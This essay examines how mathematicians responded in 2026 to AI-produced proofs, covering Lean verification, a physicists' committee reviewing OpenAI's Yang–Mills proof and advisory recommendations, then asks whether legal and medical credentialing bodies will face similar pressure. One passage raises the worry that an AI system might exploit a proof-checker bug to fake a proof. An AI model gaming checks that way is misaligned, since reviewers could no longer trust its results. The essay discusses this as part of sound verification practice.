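# Whether law and medicine will follow mathematics in facing expert review of AI results

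## How mathematicians came to review AI results in 2026

In expert review, people qualified in a field examine a piece of work before others rely on it. For example, a referee reads a paper for a mathematics journal, or a senior doctor checks a junior's diagnosis. In 2026 AI systems began to produce mathematics faster than mathematicians could examine it, and the profession had to invent new ways of reviewing within a few months. Some observers took this as a preview of what law and medicine will face. Unlike mathematics, those professions have credentialing bodies, such as state bars and medical boards, which decide who may practise and can discipline the people they admit. The argument from mathematics is that these bodies will soon come under the same strain.

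### The results

The change was sudden. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) makes a rough count of famous problems solved each year, based on Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems. About three were solved per year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 were solved in 2026, all with AI.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which held that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. Howlett reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that the counterexample fitted in a tweet, so anyone with algebra software can check it. A few days later, on 24 July, Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices".

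On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, meaning that the equations stop giving a smooth solution. An unreleased OpenAI system, running roughly 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, found a flow that breaks down in finite time when a smooth external force acts on it (TVP World, *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*). In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a proof for the harder case with no external force. Tao called that proof readable but incomplete and placed it midway on a scale of how "digested" a proof is (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in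 Lean*).

Next, at the end of October, OpenAI's system proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which nobody had shown before. Yang and Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954, and physicists use it to describe the strong nuclear force. A physicist's blog post, 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), gives the background. The proof settles existence, which is half of the Millennium Prize Problem of the same name. The other half is to prove a "mass gap".

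On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after months of work on it with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge had posted no paper, only a four-page note and a vast amount of computer code. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI proved within hours of each other that two classes of computational problems, VP and VNP, are different, which settled a conjecture from 1979. Quanta Magazine reported the news in *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics that it had started that autumn.

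### How a theorem normally gains acceptance

A theorem is accepted once other mathematicians believe it, and the process of convincing them is fairly fixed. The author works out a proof, understands it, checks it and takes full responsibility for it. The author then posts a preprint, a free public draft, and sends the paper to a journal, whose editor asks specialists to referee it. Meanwhile, the author visits other departments and conferences to explain the argument and take questions. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from an advisory group of nine mathematicians, counts the author's understanding of the proof among the profession's most important norms.

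Reviewing a proof is slow even when nothing goes wrong. In Torres's account, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis on the day of the Riemann announcement. Alessandro Masullo had written the proof without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it. About eight hours after posting, Vakil added a note that several readers, using various AI models, had reported problems in the proof. AI adds to the work awaiting review, but it also finds errors faster than a careful human reader.

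By June 2026, journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. Sloman (2026) interviewed mathematicians about the problem that month in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. On 1 October arXiv, the free server where almost every modern mathematics paper appears, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the notice announcing the cap, its staff called it a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported in November that they rose again in October, to 42,152, despite the cap. These figures cover physics, computer science and other subjects as well as mathematics, so they measure the load on scientific reviewers in general.

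Five days after arXiv's cap took effect, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Quanta's reporter counted 377 separate results among them, most of which the company's model had produced from a single prompt. No journal has enough referees to review that many papers. Many of them also lacked the usual first check, by an author who understands the proof.

### What a proof checker establishes

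Mathematicians could respond at all because much of this work came with formal proofs. A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, and the one that matters here is Lean. A user writes a statement in Lean with every term defined exactly, then writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel tests it step by step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms. Human referees skip steps and get tired, and they trust authors with good reputations. The kernel is immune to all that. (Computers had helped with famous proofs for decades before this.)

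But Lean's kernel checks only the formal statement, not the English one that readers care about. In the Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London sets out four questions to ask about any Lean code written by an AI system.

The first question is whether the formal statement means the same thing as the paper's statement. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. It looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A competent reader catches this error at a glance, but other statements are much harder to read. The startup Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. A reader has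 to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions just to understand what the code states. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

The second question is whether the code compiles. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Reviewers of AI results may thus need to borrow resources from the company whose work they are reviewing.

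The third question is whether the code proves the theorem that its headline states, and the fourth is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. Kernel bugs worried people in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding them, and people wondered whether an AI system told to prove something might use a bug to fake the proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had seen no system do this unless someone asked it to. Still, a spate of bugs turned up that year in Lean and other checkers. The remedy is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people, in the hope that no two share a flaw. Breitner went further and wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness.

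The Riemann proof passed all four tests in about a day. Its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it long before anyone had a proof. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and several checking programs accepted the proof. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both statement and proof as correct. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records largely mechanical work: 175,187 modules compiled without errors, the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independent kernel checked the full proof in under half an hour. Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of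 Technology, ran these checks with Claude Code, which is related to the system that found the proof. This is a limited concern because the verdict came from the checking programs, which anyone can run again.

By contrast, around 45 per cent of OpenAI's October papers came with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Xena's author adds that OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and that he had no reason to think the remaining tests would fail, but nobody had run them yet. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, which is some evidence for the code's value.

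Even a perfect score on the four questions leaves much unsettled, including whether a result's Lean proof matches its written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one, a finding that Torres summarises. The Lean version still proves the theorem, but Lean never checked the written argument.

Checking a proof also doesn't explain it. No human has read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, and Alpöge estimated that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Pagel expects the code to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but no one yet knows how to look for them. And a kernel can't identify whose ideas a proof uses, which mattered a great deal in the Yang–Mills case.

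### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI took its Yang–Mills proof to five physicists before the public saw it. They were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and the chair, David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara. They said they had neither expected nor requested the material. KITP's page, *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, describes a broader result about quantum chromodynamics (the full theory of the strong force) and the Standard Model of particle physics, with the existence of Yang–Mills theory as one subproblem.

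The committee chose to check first and publish afterwards. On 3 November Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean code were the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code agreed with the informal account. This was more or less Buzzard's first question. Outsiders could not yet see the code or the written proof. On 5 November Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that mathematicians were pressing the committee to publish, and that it hoped to release the Lean code the following week, though the 1,147 pages of written proof would have to wait.

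The committee reported its findings in its fourth statement, dated 25 November. The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The five members therefore wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The result stands, but it took physicists to work out what the machine should check. The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction.

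In the same statement, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) gave up the policy that had caused the row. They still favoured a short, fixed hold before release, which they compared to the few days that arXiv's moderators take over a submission. But they did not think the group applying such a rule should also set it. The committee would delay nothing until physicists had discussed the matter openly, preferably under a professional society. That day it released everything else it had from OpenAI, marked each item as unassessed, and included the problems it already knew about.

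Five senior physicists needed up to a month to review one formal theorem, even though a computer had already established its validity. Other researchers have since sent the committee their own work on Yang–Mills theory. The committee cannot promise to review every submission and is looking for more experts to help.

### The Advisory Group and its recommendations

The Yang–Mills committee reviewed particular proofs, while the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) tries to set terms for how companies release proofs. AGMAI grew out of a protest statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed by late September. The statement called on mathematicians and AI companies to deal urgently with the problems it described. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They declined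 and, with the company's agreement, set up AGMAI as an independent group instead and invited others to join.

AGMAI has nine unpaid members: François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group and helps with legal advice, computing and communications. Its first task was urgent because OpenAI had announced that it had many significant results without giving any details. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) acknowledged that the group was in a weak position because its members are not a representative sample of mathematicians, the companies would probably try to spin whatever it wrote, and a lab could ignore it. Hairer joined anyway, partly because refusing to advise a company that asks how to do better would make it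 hard to complain afterwards.

The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and got over 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September and reported that "a clear plurality" of those who replied supported them. Its first recommendation is that the labs stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models altogether. The rest are for labs that continue.

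The advice depends on whether anybody understands the proof. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual process of preprint, peer review and talks applies, however much of the work an AI system did. If nobody understands the paper yet, the lab takes on duties that would normally fall to an author. It should search the literature and cite whoever first had the ideas, even if its model arrived at them independently. It should have the model write up the proof in the ordinary style of a mathematics paper and formalise it as far as possible. If a formal proof would take too long, the lab should say plainly how far the work has got. The paper should go in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls. The lab should also publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost of the computation.

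Another request is that a lab releasing many results together disclose how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models tried and failed to solve. Otherwise outsiders see only the successes and cannot judge how reliable the system is.

Finally, AGMAI wants the labs to pay for the human work of understanding what they release. It proposes that existing non-profits distribute the money, so that neither the labs nor AGMAI decides which work gets support.

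OpenAI released the 722 papers one week later in a repository under its own name on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Buzzard found that some of the formal proofs were unfinished. Later that month, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and took a position on responsibility similar to AGMAI's. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) states that "neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces" the duty of authors to understand a paper in detail and answer for its claims. The mathematicians allowed one exception, for large teams that spell out who did what, as laboratory scientists do. They also wanted departments to give credit for turning verified AI proofs into something people can read, work that hardly existed a year earlier.

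### Objections within the profession

Some object to mathematicians helping AI companies publish at all. The Association for Human Mathematics rejected the October release the day after it appeared. AHM (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had relied on the Advisory Group for legitimacy while ignoring the group's first request, and called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". It denied that the release advances mathematics and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. These objections concern what counts as progress, which a proof checker cannot assess, rather than whether the theorems are true.

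An earlier and milder protest is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses. It came out of a workshop of around 60 researchers and policymakers at Leiden University in the autumn of 2025 and was published on 2 June, before any of the summer's results. The drafters wanted mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to put every paper through peer review. They also wanted public money and legal help for universities, so that academics could keep up with private companies. They were as concerned about openness as about errors. Sloman notes that after Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, more than a year passed before its methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. One of the drafters, Harris, complained in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics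 as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that company publicity distorts the purpose of mathematics, which Harris believes is to expand human understanding. The Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page has listed 4,487 names.

Some mathematicians had concerns that went beyond their own subject. In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society asked its president to declare an AI "emergency", and another 500 mathematicians later added their names. The society held a conference on 29 October. About 300 people attended at its London building and another 700 followed online, according to *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026).

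### What the reviewers can enforce

None of these people can stop anyone from using a theorem, and no law makes anyone wait for a referee before citing one or building software on it. AGMAI acknowledges that it has no decision-making power at any company. The Yang–Mills committee could hold back OpenAI's proof for a few weeks only because OpenAI had handed it over, and the other researchers who have sent in work can still publish whenever they like. Mathematicians take a certificate from the Lean and Mathlib communities very seriously, but it has no legal force. A journal can reject a paper, and arXiv can refuse a third submission in a month, but the author can still put the file on a personal website, which is where Alpöge posted the note on the Riemann hypothesis.

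## The argument that law and medicine come next

State bars and medical boards can stop people from practising law and medicine, but mathematicians have no such power over who does mathematics. Anyone who uses the events of 2026 to predict what will happen in law and medicine therefore has to say which parts of those events would also apply there. Most people who have made the comparison were thinking about jobs and said little about who would check the work.

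### Who has made the comparison

The best-known remark comes from Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later ran the checks on the Riemann proof. At the July congress in Philadelphia, he suggested to Howlett that mathematics could be "the canary in the coal mine", an early warning for many other kinds of work. A fuller version appeared in August in The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, after about 40 mathematicians had met at OpenAI's offices to discuss the future of their subject. Sutherland suggested there that some AI companies chose mathematics because it stands in for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence. The companies will then apply the same systems to other fields.

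Sutherland claimed that a system that can do research mathematics can do other hard intellectual work, but did not name law or medicine. The mathematician Po-Shen Loh, in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026), applies similar logic to every industry and every job, but expects too few people for all the work that needs doing.

Saunders (2026), in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, borrows Sutherland's phrase and reads the mathematicians' protest as a preview of what the rest of the university will face. Saunders objects to calls to slow down because, if the tools work, everyone else would go without the results so that people already in the field could adjust at their own pace. But Saunders concedes that some professions have won a weaker version of this arrangement through state licensing. Saunders gives the example of American doctors after the Flexner Report,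 a 1910 survey of medical schools. The state decides who may practise, and the profession helps set the rules.

That concession weakens the forecast. Lawyers and doctors face a legal barrier to using AI results that mathematicians did not. The barrier might keep AI results out of ordinary practice altogether, or let them in slowly enough for the existing checks to keep up.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, is interested in how outsiders recognise an expert. Few people can follow Terence Tao's work, but many know what it means to solve a famous problem. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, argues that solving one used to be evidence of two things, that the solver was skilled and that the new ideas in the solution were useful. An AI system that solves the problem "the hard way", without ideas that people can reuse, breaks both links. (Goedecke isn't sure that AI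 systems do lack such ideas, and gives no weight to the view that they never could have them.)

Goedecke applies this to software, but it's easy to extend to law and medicine. A well-organised brief used to be decent evidence that its author had read the cases, and a thorough clinical note suggested that a doctor had examined the patient with care. If an AI system can produce either in seconds, a judge or a senior doctor has to look for other evidence that this work was done, even when the brief and the note are good.

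Other sources start from law and medicine rather than mathematics. Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise*, an interview from before the mathematics results, discusses both fields and how their licensing boards will deal with AI. The guest hopes that AI will help people who can't afford a lawyer or a doctor. *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, from CLEAR, an association of professional regulators, summarises an opinion piece on whether AI systems that assess a person's circumstances and recommend a course of action should carry the same accountability as a licensed adviser.

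### The argument in four premises

Each person quoted above makes part of the argument about credentialing bodies. The version below is a reconstruction that combines those parts, and the people quoted might not accept all of it.

1. In mathematics, AI results at expert level outran ordinary review, so mathematicians created special review.
2. AI systems reach the same level in legal and medical work.
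3. Nobody can safely rely on such results until experts have checked them, and the existing checks will not cope.
4. The task of checking falls to credentialing bodies.

The conclusion is that credentialing bodies will face the same pressure as mathematicians did, and will face it next.

Premise 1 is well supported. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, recalls telling audiences in January that AI had not yet had a substantial impact on mathematics. By mid-November, Avigad was describing arXiv and the journals as overwhelmed by AI-generated content. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a company notice of 21 September, reports that a model the company began training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems 24 days later.

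The writing was a problem as well as the volume. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, calls OpenAI's October release a watershed and praises some of its ideas, but finds the papers "atrociously written" and a few of them wrong. A correct proof that is badly written can take a referee longer to check than a wrong one with an obvious gap. By contrast, the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was hard to find but, as Schneier and Rafi (2026) point out in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, quick to check. Expert-level results therefore overwhelm reviewers only when each one takes a lot of expert time to check, and premise 3 depends on whether that is true of a brief or a diagnosis.

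Some lawyers reject premise 2. e-Discovery Team's *Something Big Is Happening*, a law blog's reply to an essay predicting mass displacement, argues that the benchmarks behind such predictions mostly cover software and other structured digital tasks, and that coding is not law or medicine. It adds that courts, regulators and insurers slow the adoption of a technology however capable it is. The objection about institutions seems stronger than the one about benchmarks. Schneier and Rafi wrote on 28 August that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result eleven days later. An objection to premise 2 needs to explain why skill at mathematics wouldn't carry over, because a list of things AI systems can't yet do may be out of date within weeks.

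Premise 4 is about institutions, and people rarely argue for it. It relies on a loose use of the word "review", which can make it seem obvious that if AI results need official checking, the official bodies for lawyers and doctors will do it.

### Four activities that go by the name of review

People use "review" for at least four activities. Expert review in the strict sense means judging a particular result, such as a proof, brief or diagnosis. A licensing body reviews a person's training and record to decide whether that person may practise. A regulator reviews a tool as a whole to decide whether a company may sell it. After harm occurs, a court or disciplinary board may review what happened to decide who was at fault and what the penalty should be.

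| Activity | Mathematics | Law in the United States | Medicine in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a result | Referees and other readers, with help from proof checkers | Opposing lawyers and judges | Colleagues, pharmacists and journal referees |
| Licensing a practitioner | Nobody | State bars and state supreme courts | State medical boards |
| Approving a product | Nobody | Nobody, for most legal software | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for software that counts as a medical device |
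| Disciplining someone after harm | Nobody with legal power | Courts and state bars | State medical boards |

Only the top row has an entry for mathematics. The committee that examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof and the people who compiled the Riemann code each judged a result. The Advisory Group (AGMAI) only advises companies, so it doesn't judge results.

The official bodies in law and medicine spend their time on the other rows. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor who studies licensing, told the Economic Innovation Group that a state legislature usually passes a "practice act" for a profession, which requires a licence and creates a board. The board interprets the act, sets some of the detailed requirements and makes the final decision on who gets in. About one in five American workers needs such a licence, Allensworth told the online magazine Persuasion. She said in Legal Talk Network's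 *The Licensing Racket Takes Aim at Professional Licensing in America* (2025) that lawyers regulate themselves even more than the other licensed professions do. The American Bar Association can't disbar anyone, though many people think it is in charge.

Medical boards and state bars usually learn of a piece of work because somebody has complained about it. They do not read prescriptions before pharmacists fill them or briefs before lawyers file them. The Federation of State Medical Boards alone has 69 members, according to *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, an August 2026 talk to regulators by Sherman. A board could respond to AI by changing its rules or punishing more people, but it would need different staff and powers to check AI results one at a time.

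The threat of disciplinary action affects AI results indirectly by giving professionals a reason to check them. Baggs (2026), in *Sanctions Frameworks for AI-Related Misconduct*, warns British professionals that unchecked AI work can lead to penalties from a regulator or a court, and occasionally to police involvement. The professional who uses the tool remains responsible for checking its work.

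Product approval copes best with a large volume of AI results, because one decision covers every later result. Its weakness is that the same decision also covers every setting where the product is used. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed researchers about a federal order on AI. One of them, Bergman, complained that the government reviews the model, whereas the risk to patients arises where a clinic uses it. The same model might be safe in a hospital with a pharmacist nearby and unsafe in a phone app.

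The contrast between mathematics and the licensed professions is weaker in one respect, because mathematicians also judge people when they examine doctoral students and hire colleagues. AI is pushing them to do this more carefully. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) say in *Mathematics of the Future* that an AI system can now produce a decent result within an hour, so a list of papers no longer shows much about its author. They want departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination. The Harvard CMSA summit likewise gave mathematics departments hiring suggestions they could act on immediately. In this respect mathematicians are moving towards what bars and medical boards have always done, although someone who fails to get a mathematics job may still prove theorems.

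### Expert reviewers and expert standards

"Expert checking" in premise 3 is also ambiguous. It might mean that an expert does the checking, or that the checking is as good as an expert's. Often only one of these is true. Lean's kernel isn't an expert, but it checks the steps of a proof more strictly than any referee. A program that looks up every case cited in a brief could do that part of the job better than a tired law partner. A doctor who approves a hundred AI-written notes in an hour is an expert, but the review falls far below an expert standard.

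Mathematicians left the proof steps to programs and handled the formal statement themselves. Lawyers and doctors might similarly leave the routine work to software and do the rest themselves.

Which meaning applies matters for premise 4. Licences belong to people, so if the law requires an expert reviewer, credentialing bodies control who may do the checking. If the law requires only an expert standard, other organisations can compete for the work, including firms in the AI assurance industry, which audit and test AI systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) considers turning AI assurance into a profession, with training, certification and codes of conduct like those of doctors and lawyers. The people who check a medical AI system might then hold a credential from a body other than a medical board.

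### Four test cases

The distinctions are easier to apply to particular results.

Suppose first that an AI system proves a theorem. Other people then judge the result, and nothing else is required. The author needs no licence, no regulator has to approve the model for use in number theory, and the penalty for a wrong proof is embarrassment.

Suppose a lawyer files a brief that an AI system wrote. The citations are genuine and the quotations are accurate, but no court has ever adopted the central theory. A clerk or a program can confirm the citations, but neither a program nor a panel of professors can confirm the theory. The professors can only say whether it is plausible and guess how a court will rule. The opposing lawyers attack it, the judge accepts or rejects it, and an appeal court may have the last word. The state bar has no part in judging the theory, but it would become involved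 over the lawyer's conduct if the lawyer had lied to the court or hadn't read the brief.

As in mathematics, the AI system has produced something new that takes expertise to assess. But a court makes a new theory law by adopting it, whereas a theorem was true before anyone proved it. This is the point of the e-Discovery blog's claim that people, not evidence, decide cases. A judge also has to give the parties a decision, while a referee who is short of time can put off a paper for a year.

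A prescription renewal is different. Suppose a patient has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for five years, and an AI system renews the prescription after asking a few questions. The renewal raises no new problem for an expert to solve, and most renewals would be fine without review. But all four activities are still involved. A pharmacist may judge the result, and a regulator may have to approve the software. State law reserves prescribing for licence holders, so someone has to specify whose licence the AI system is working under. If the patient has developed a kidney problem that the questions missed, a board may want to know whom to discipline.

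Credentialing bodies have a lot to do in this case, but very little of it resembles what the mathematicians did. They have to decide whether the AI system may do the job at all, and a medical board that thinks not can bring a case for unauthorised practice. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology vendor, reports that Pennsylvania's Board of Medicine has brought such a case against an AI platform, and presents it as the first AI enforcement action based on unauthorised practice.

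Finally, suppose an AI system reads thousands of papers and proposes that a cheap existing drug would slow a rare disease, and a researcher submits the hypothesis to a journal. This is the closest medical counterpart to an AI theorem. The claim is new, its author may not fully understand how the system reached it, and the editor has to find referees among the few people who know the disease. If AI systems start producing such hypotheses by the hundred, medical journals will have the same trouble as mathematics journals. Their problem may be worse, because referees can't settle whether the drug works, and no software can check it the way a proof checker checks a proof. Settling it takes a clinical trial, which needs patients, money and often years.

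No licensing board reviews the hypothesis at any stage. Journals, funders and research ethics committees deal with it, and later perhaps the FDA.

The cases do not fit premise 4 well. The two that most resemble an AI theorem are the brief, which judges evaluate, and the hypothesis, which referees evaluate. A medical board has the most to do in the renewal case, where the result is routine. Courts and medical journals seem more likely than licensing bodies to face the strain that mathematicians felt.

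Premise 4 could be restated to say that credentialing bodies, even if they don't review AI results themselves, could come under pressure to say who must review them and to license the AI systems that produce them. Bressman and colleagues come closest to a worked-out proposal, which Penn LDI has summarized. They would license clinical AI roughly as states license doctors, with practice standards, continuing surveillance and something like continuing education. Ideally, a new federal digital licensing board would be in charge. The FDA could keep its role in assessing products before sale, which would spare developers from applying to 50 states, and selected health systems with AI expertise would help to introduce the tools. State medical boards could handle continuing oversight and discipline. This would certainly give the boards more work, but they would supervise AI systems as they supervise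 doctors, without examining each decision before a patient relied on it.

### If the AI never erred

People usually want experts to check AI results because AI systems make mistakes. To test whether there are other reasons, we can ask whether anyone would still demand review if legal and medical AIs never made mistakes.

It isn't obvious what it would mean for an AI never to err. Naked Capitalism's *AI's Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate* (2025), an article about health care, describes an attempt to predict which students would finish their degrees on time. The best algorithms were right about 80 per cent of the time. Many students had identical records, including grades, age and income, but only some finished on time. Similarly, two patients with the same test results can take the same drug and only one of them recover. A perfect medical AI would therefore always make the best decision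 the available information allowed, but some of its patients would still die. A perfect legal AI is harder to define, because a new legal question may have no right answer until a court gives one. The most anyone could ask is that it never misstate the law or the facts and never miss a better argument.

Judged on accuracy alone, review of these systems would do harm, because a reviewer who disagreed with the AI would always be wrong. Review would also cost money, which would keep legal and medical help from the people the Marketplace guest hoped it would reach. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, predicts that all research mathematicians will soon know how it feels to be "unable to keep up" with AI. A reviewer in that position can do little except approve the result or obstruct it.

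The best reply is that nobody would know the AI never made mistakes. People could learn this only by checking a great many results, and they would have to repeat the checks for each new version of the system or new group of patients. This is a good reply, but it supports heavy testing at the start and spot checks afterwards rather than a permanent rule that an expert must read every result.

Mathematics comes close to a real example. After several checking programs had accepted the Riemann proof, hardly anybody doubted the theorem, but mathematicians still wanted people to work through the argument. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, one of the organisers of the Leiden Declaration, told The Washington Post that a proof nobody understands doesn't become part of the literature. Her reason is that understanding is the point of mathematics, whereas somebody with pneumonia mainly wants the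 right antibiotic. Lawyers and doctors would therefore need reasons of their own to go on reviewing the work of a perfect AI, and there are three serious candidates.

The most familiar reason for keeping expert review is answerability. When a decision goes badly for someone, a person should have to explain it and stand to lose something over it. A bereaved family wants to question a doctor, even if the doctor did nothing wrong. The best reply is that a company can answer for its product without anyone having read the particular result. It can pay compensation and lose its permission to operate, and a perfect AI could presumably explain its decisions better than most doctors do. This reply deals well with compensation but does less for the family, who may want to face somebody who made a choice and could have made another. Even so, the family wants someone to take responsibility, and a person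 can do that by signing off on the decision without repeating the expert work.

Consent is another candidate. A decision can be medically right and still not be what the patient wants. A woman of 85 may refuse chemotherapy that would give her six more months, and a client may turn down a good settlement to get a public hearing. These choices belong to the patient and the client, however accurate the AI is, so consent gives no special role to a reviewing expert. It could even count against compulsory review, since a competent adult might prefer an unreviewed AI opinion today to a reviewed one later. Consent does require that people understand what they're agreeing to, and some will need another person's help with that, but giving that help is a different job from checking the AI's work.

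The remaining candidate is legitimacy, which matters most in court. A judge's prison sentence binds because the judge holds a public office, and an equally wise sentence from a passer-by would bind nobody. A legislature might give an AI system that authority, much as the law already lets cameras catch speeding drivers, although those drivers can contest the fine before a human court. Sentencing is also partly a decision about how severe a society wants to be, so there may be no correct answer for even a perfect AI to find. Legitimacy is therefore a strong reason to keep human judges, but a weaker reason to make a lawyer check every AI-drafted contract, and almost no reason to make a doctor review a prescription for blood-pressure tablets.

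These reasons would keep people involved in law and medicine even if AI systems were perfect. People would still have to take responsibility and agree to treatment, and someone with authority would have to decide court cases. But none of these reasons requires an expert to review every result. For most legal and medical work, premise 3 therefore depends on how often AI systems err and whether reviewers catch the errors.

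### What "next" can mean

If "next" means later in time, the conclusion is already false. Officials in law and medicine were examining AI output well before the summer's events in mathematics. By October 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 health-related AI tools, according to *Licensure and Regulatory Implications in the Face of the AI Revolution* (Martin, 2025). Nearly two-thirds of doctors were using AI in 2024, up from 38 per cent the year before. Judges normally catch lawyers' mistakes, but in a Reuters report cited by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, two US federal judges said that the use of AI had led to errors in their own rulings.

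On 3 November 2025 a member of the New York State Assembly introduced a bill on AI in professional fields, including medicine. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would require developers to consult experts in the field when building and maintaining such systems. Experts would then be involved before a system produced any results, a stage that mathematicians have barely discussed.

Much of the AI work that mathematicians received was good, and only a few people in the world could tell how good. Law and medicine are better described as "next" if they begin to receive large amounts of similar work, such as briefs with clever new theories or treatment plans that depart from the guidelines for reasons that might be sound. The best-known failures in court involved AI output that was worse than a competent professional's, such as citations to cases that didn't exist. Those errors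 are easy to expose, because anyone with a legal database can look up a citation. A judge can throw out a brief that cites an invented case, but has to read one with a promising new argument, along with the other side's reply, which an AI system may also have written.

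## Whether skill at mathematics carries over to legal and medical work

Law and medicine will receive large amounts of good but hard-to-judge AI work only if AI systems get as good at those subjects as they are at mathematics. Premise 2 is that they will. One test of this premise is whether the training that taught AI systems mathematics also works in other subjects. The other is how well they have done on legal and medical tasks.

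### Why mathematics suits AI training

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text. Companies then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In mathematics, a program can compute this score, called a verifiable reward. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that mathematical problems are well posed and have unambiguous solutions, often a single number or expression.

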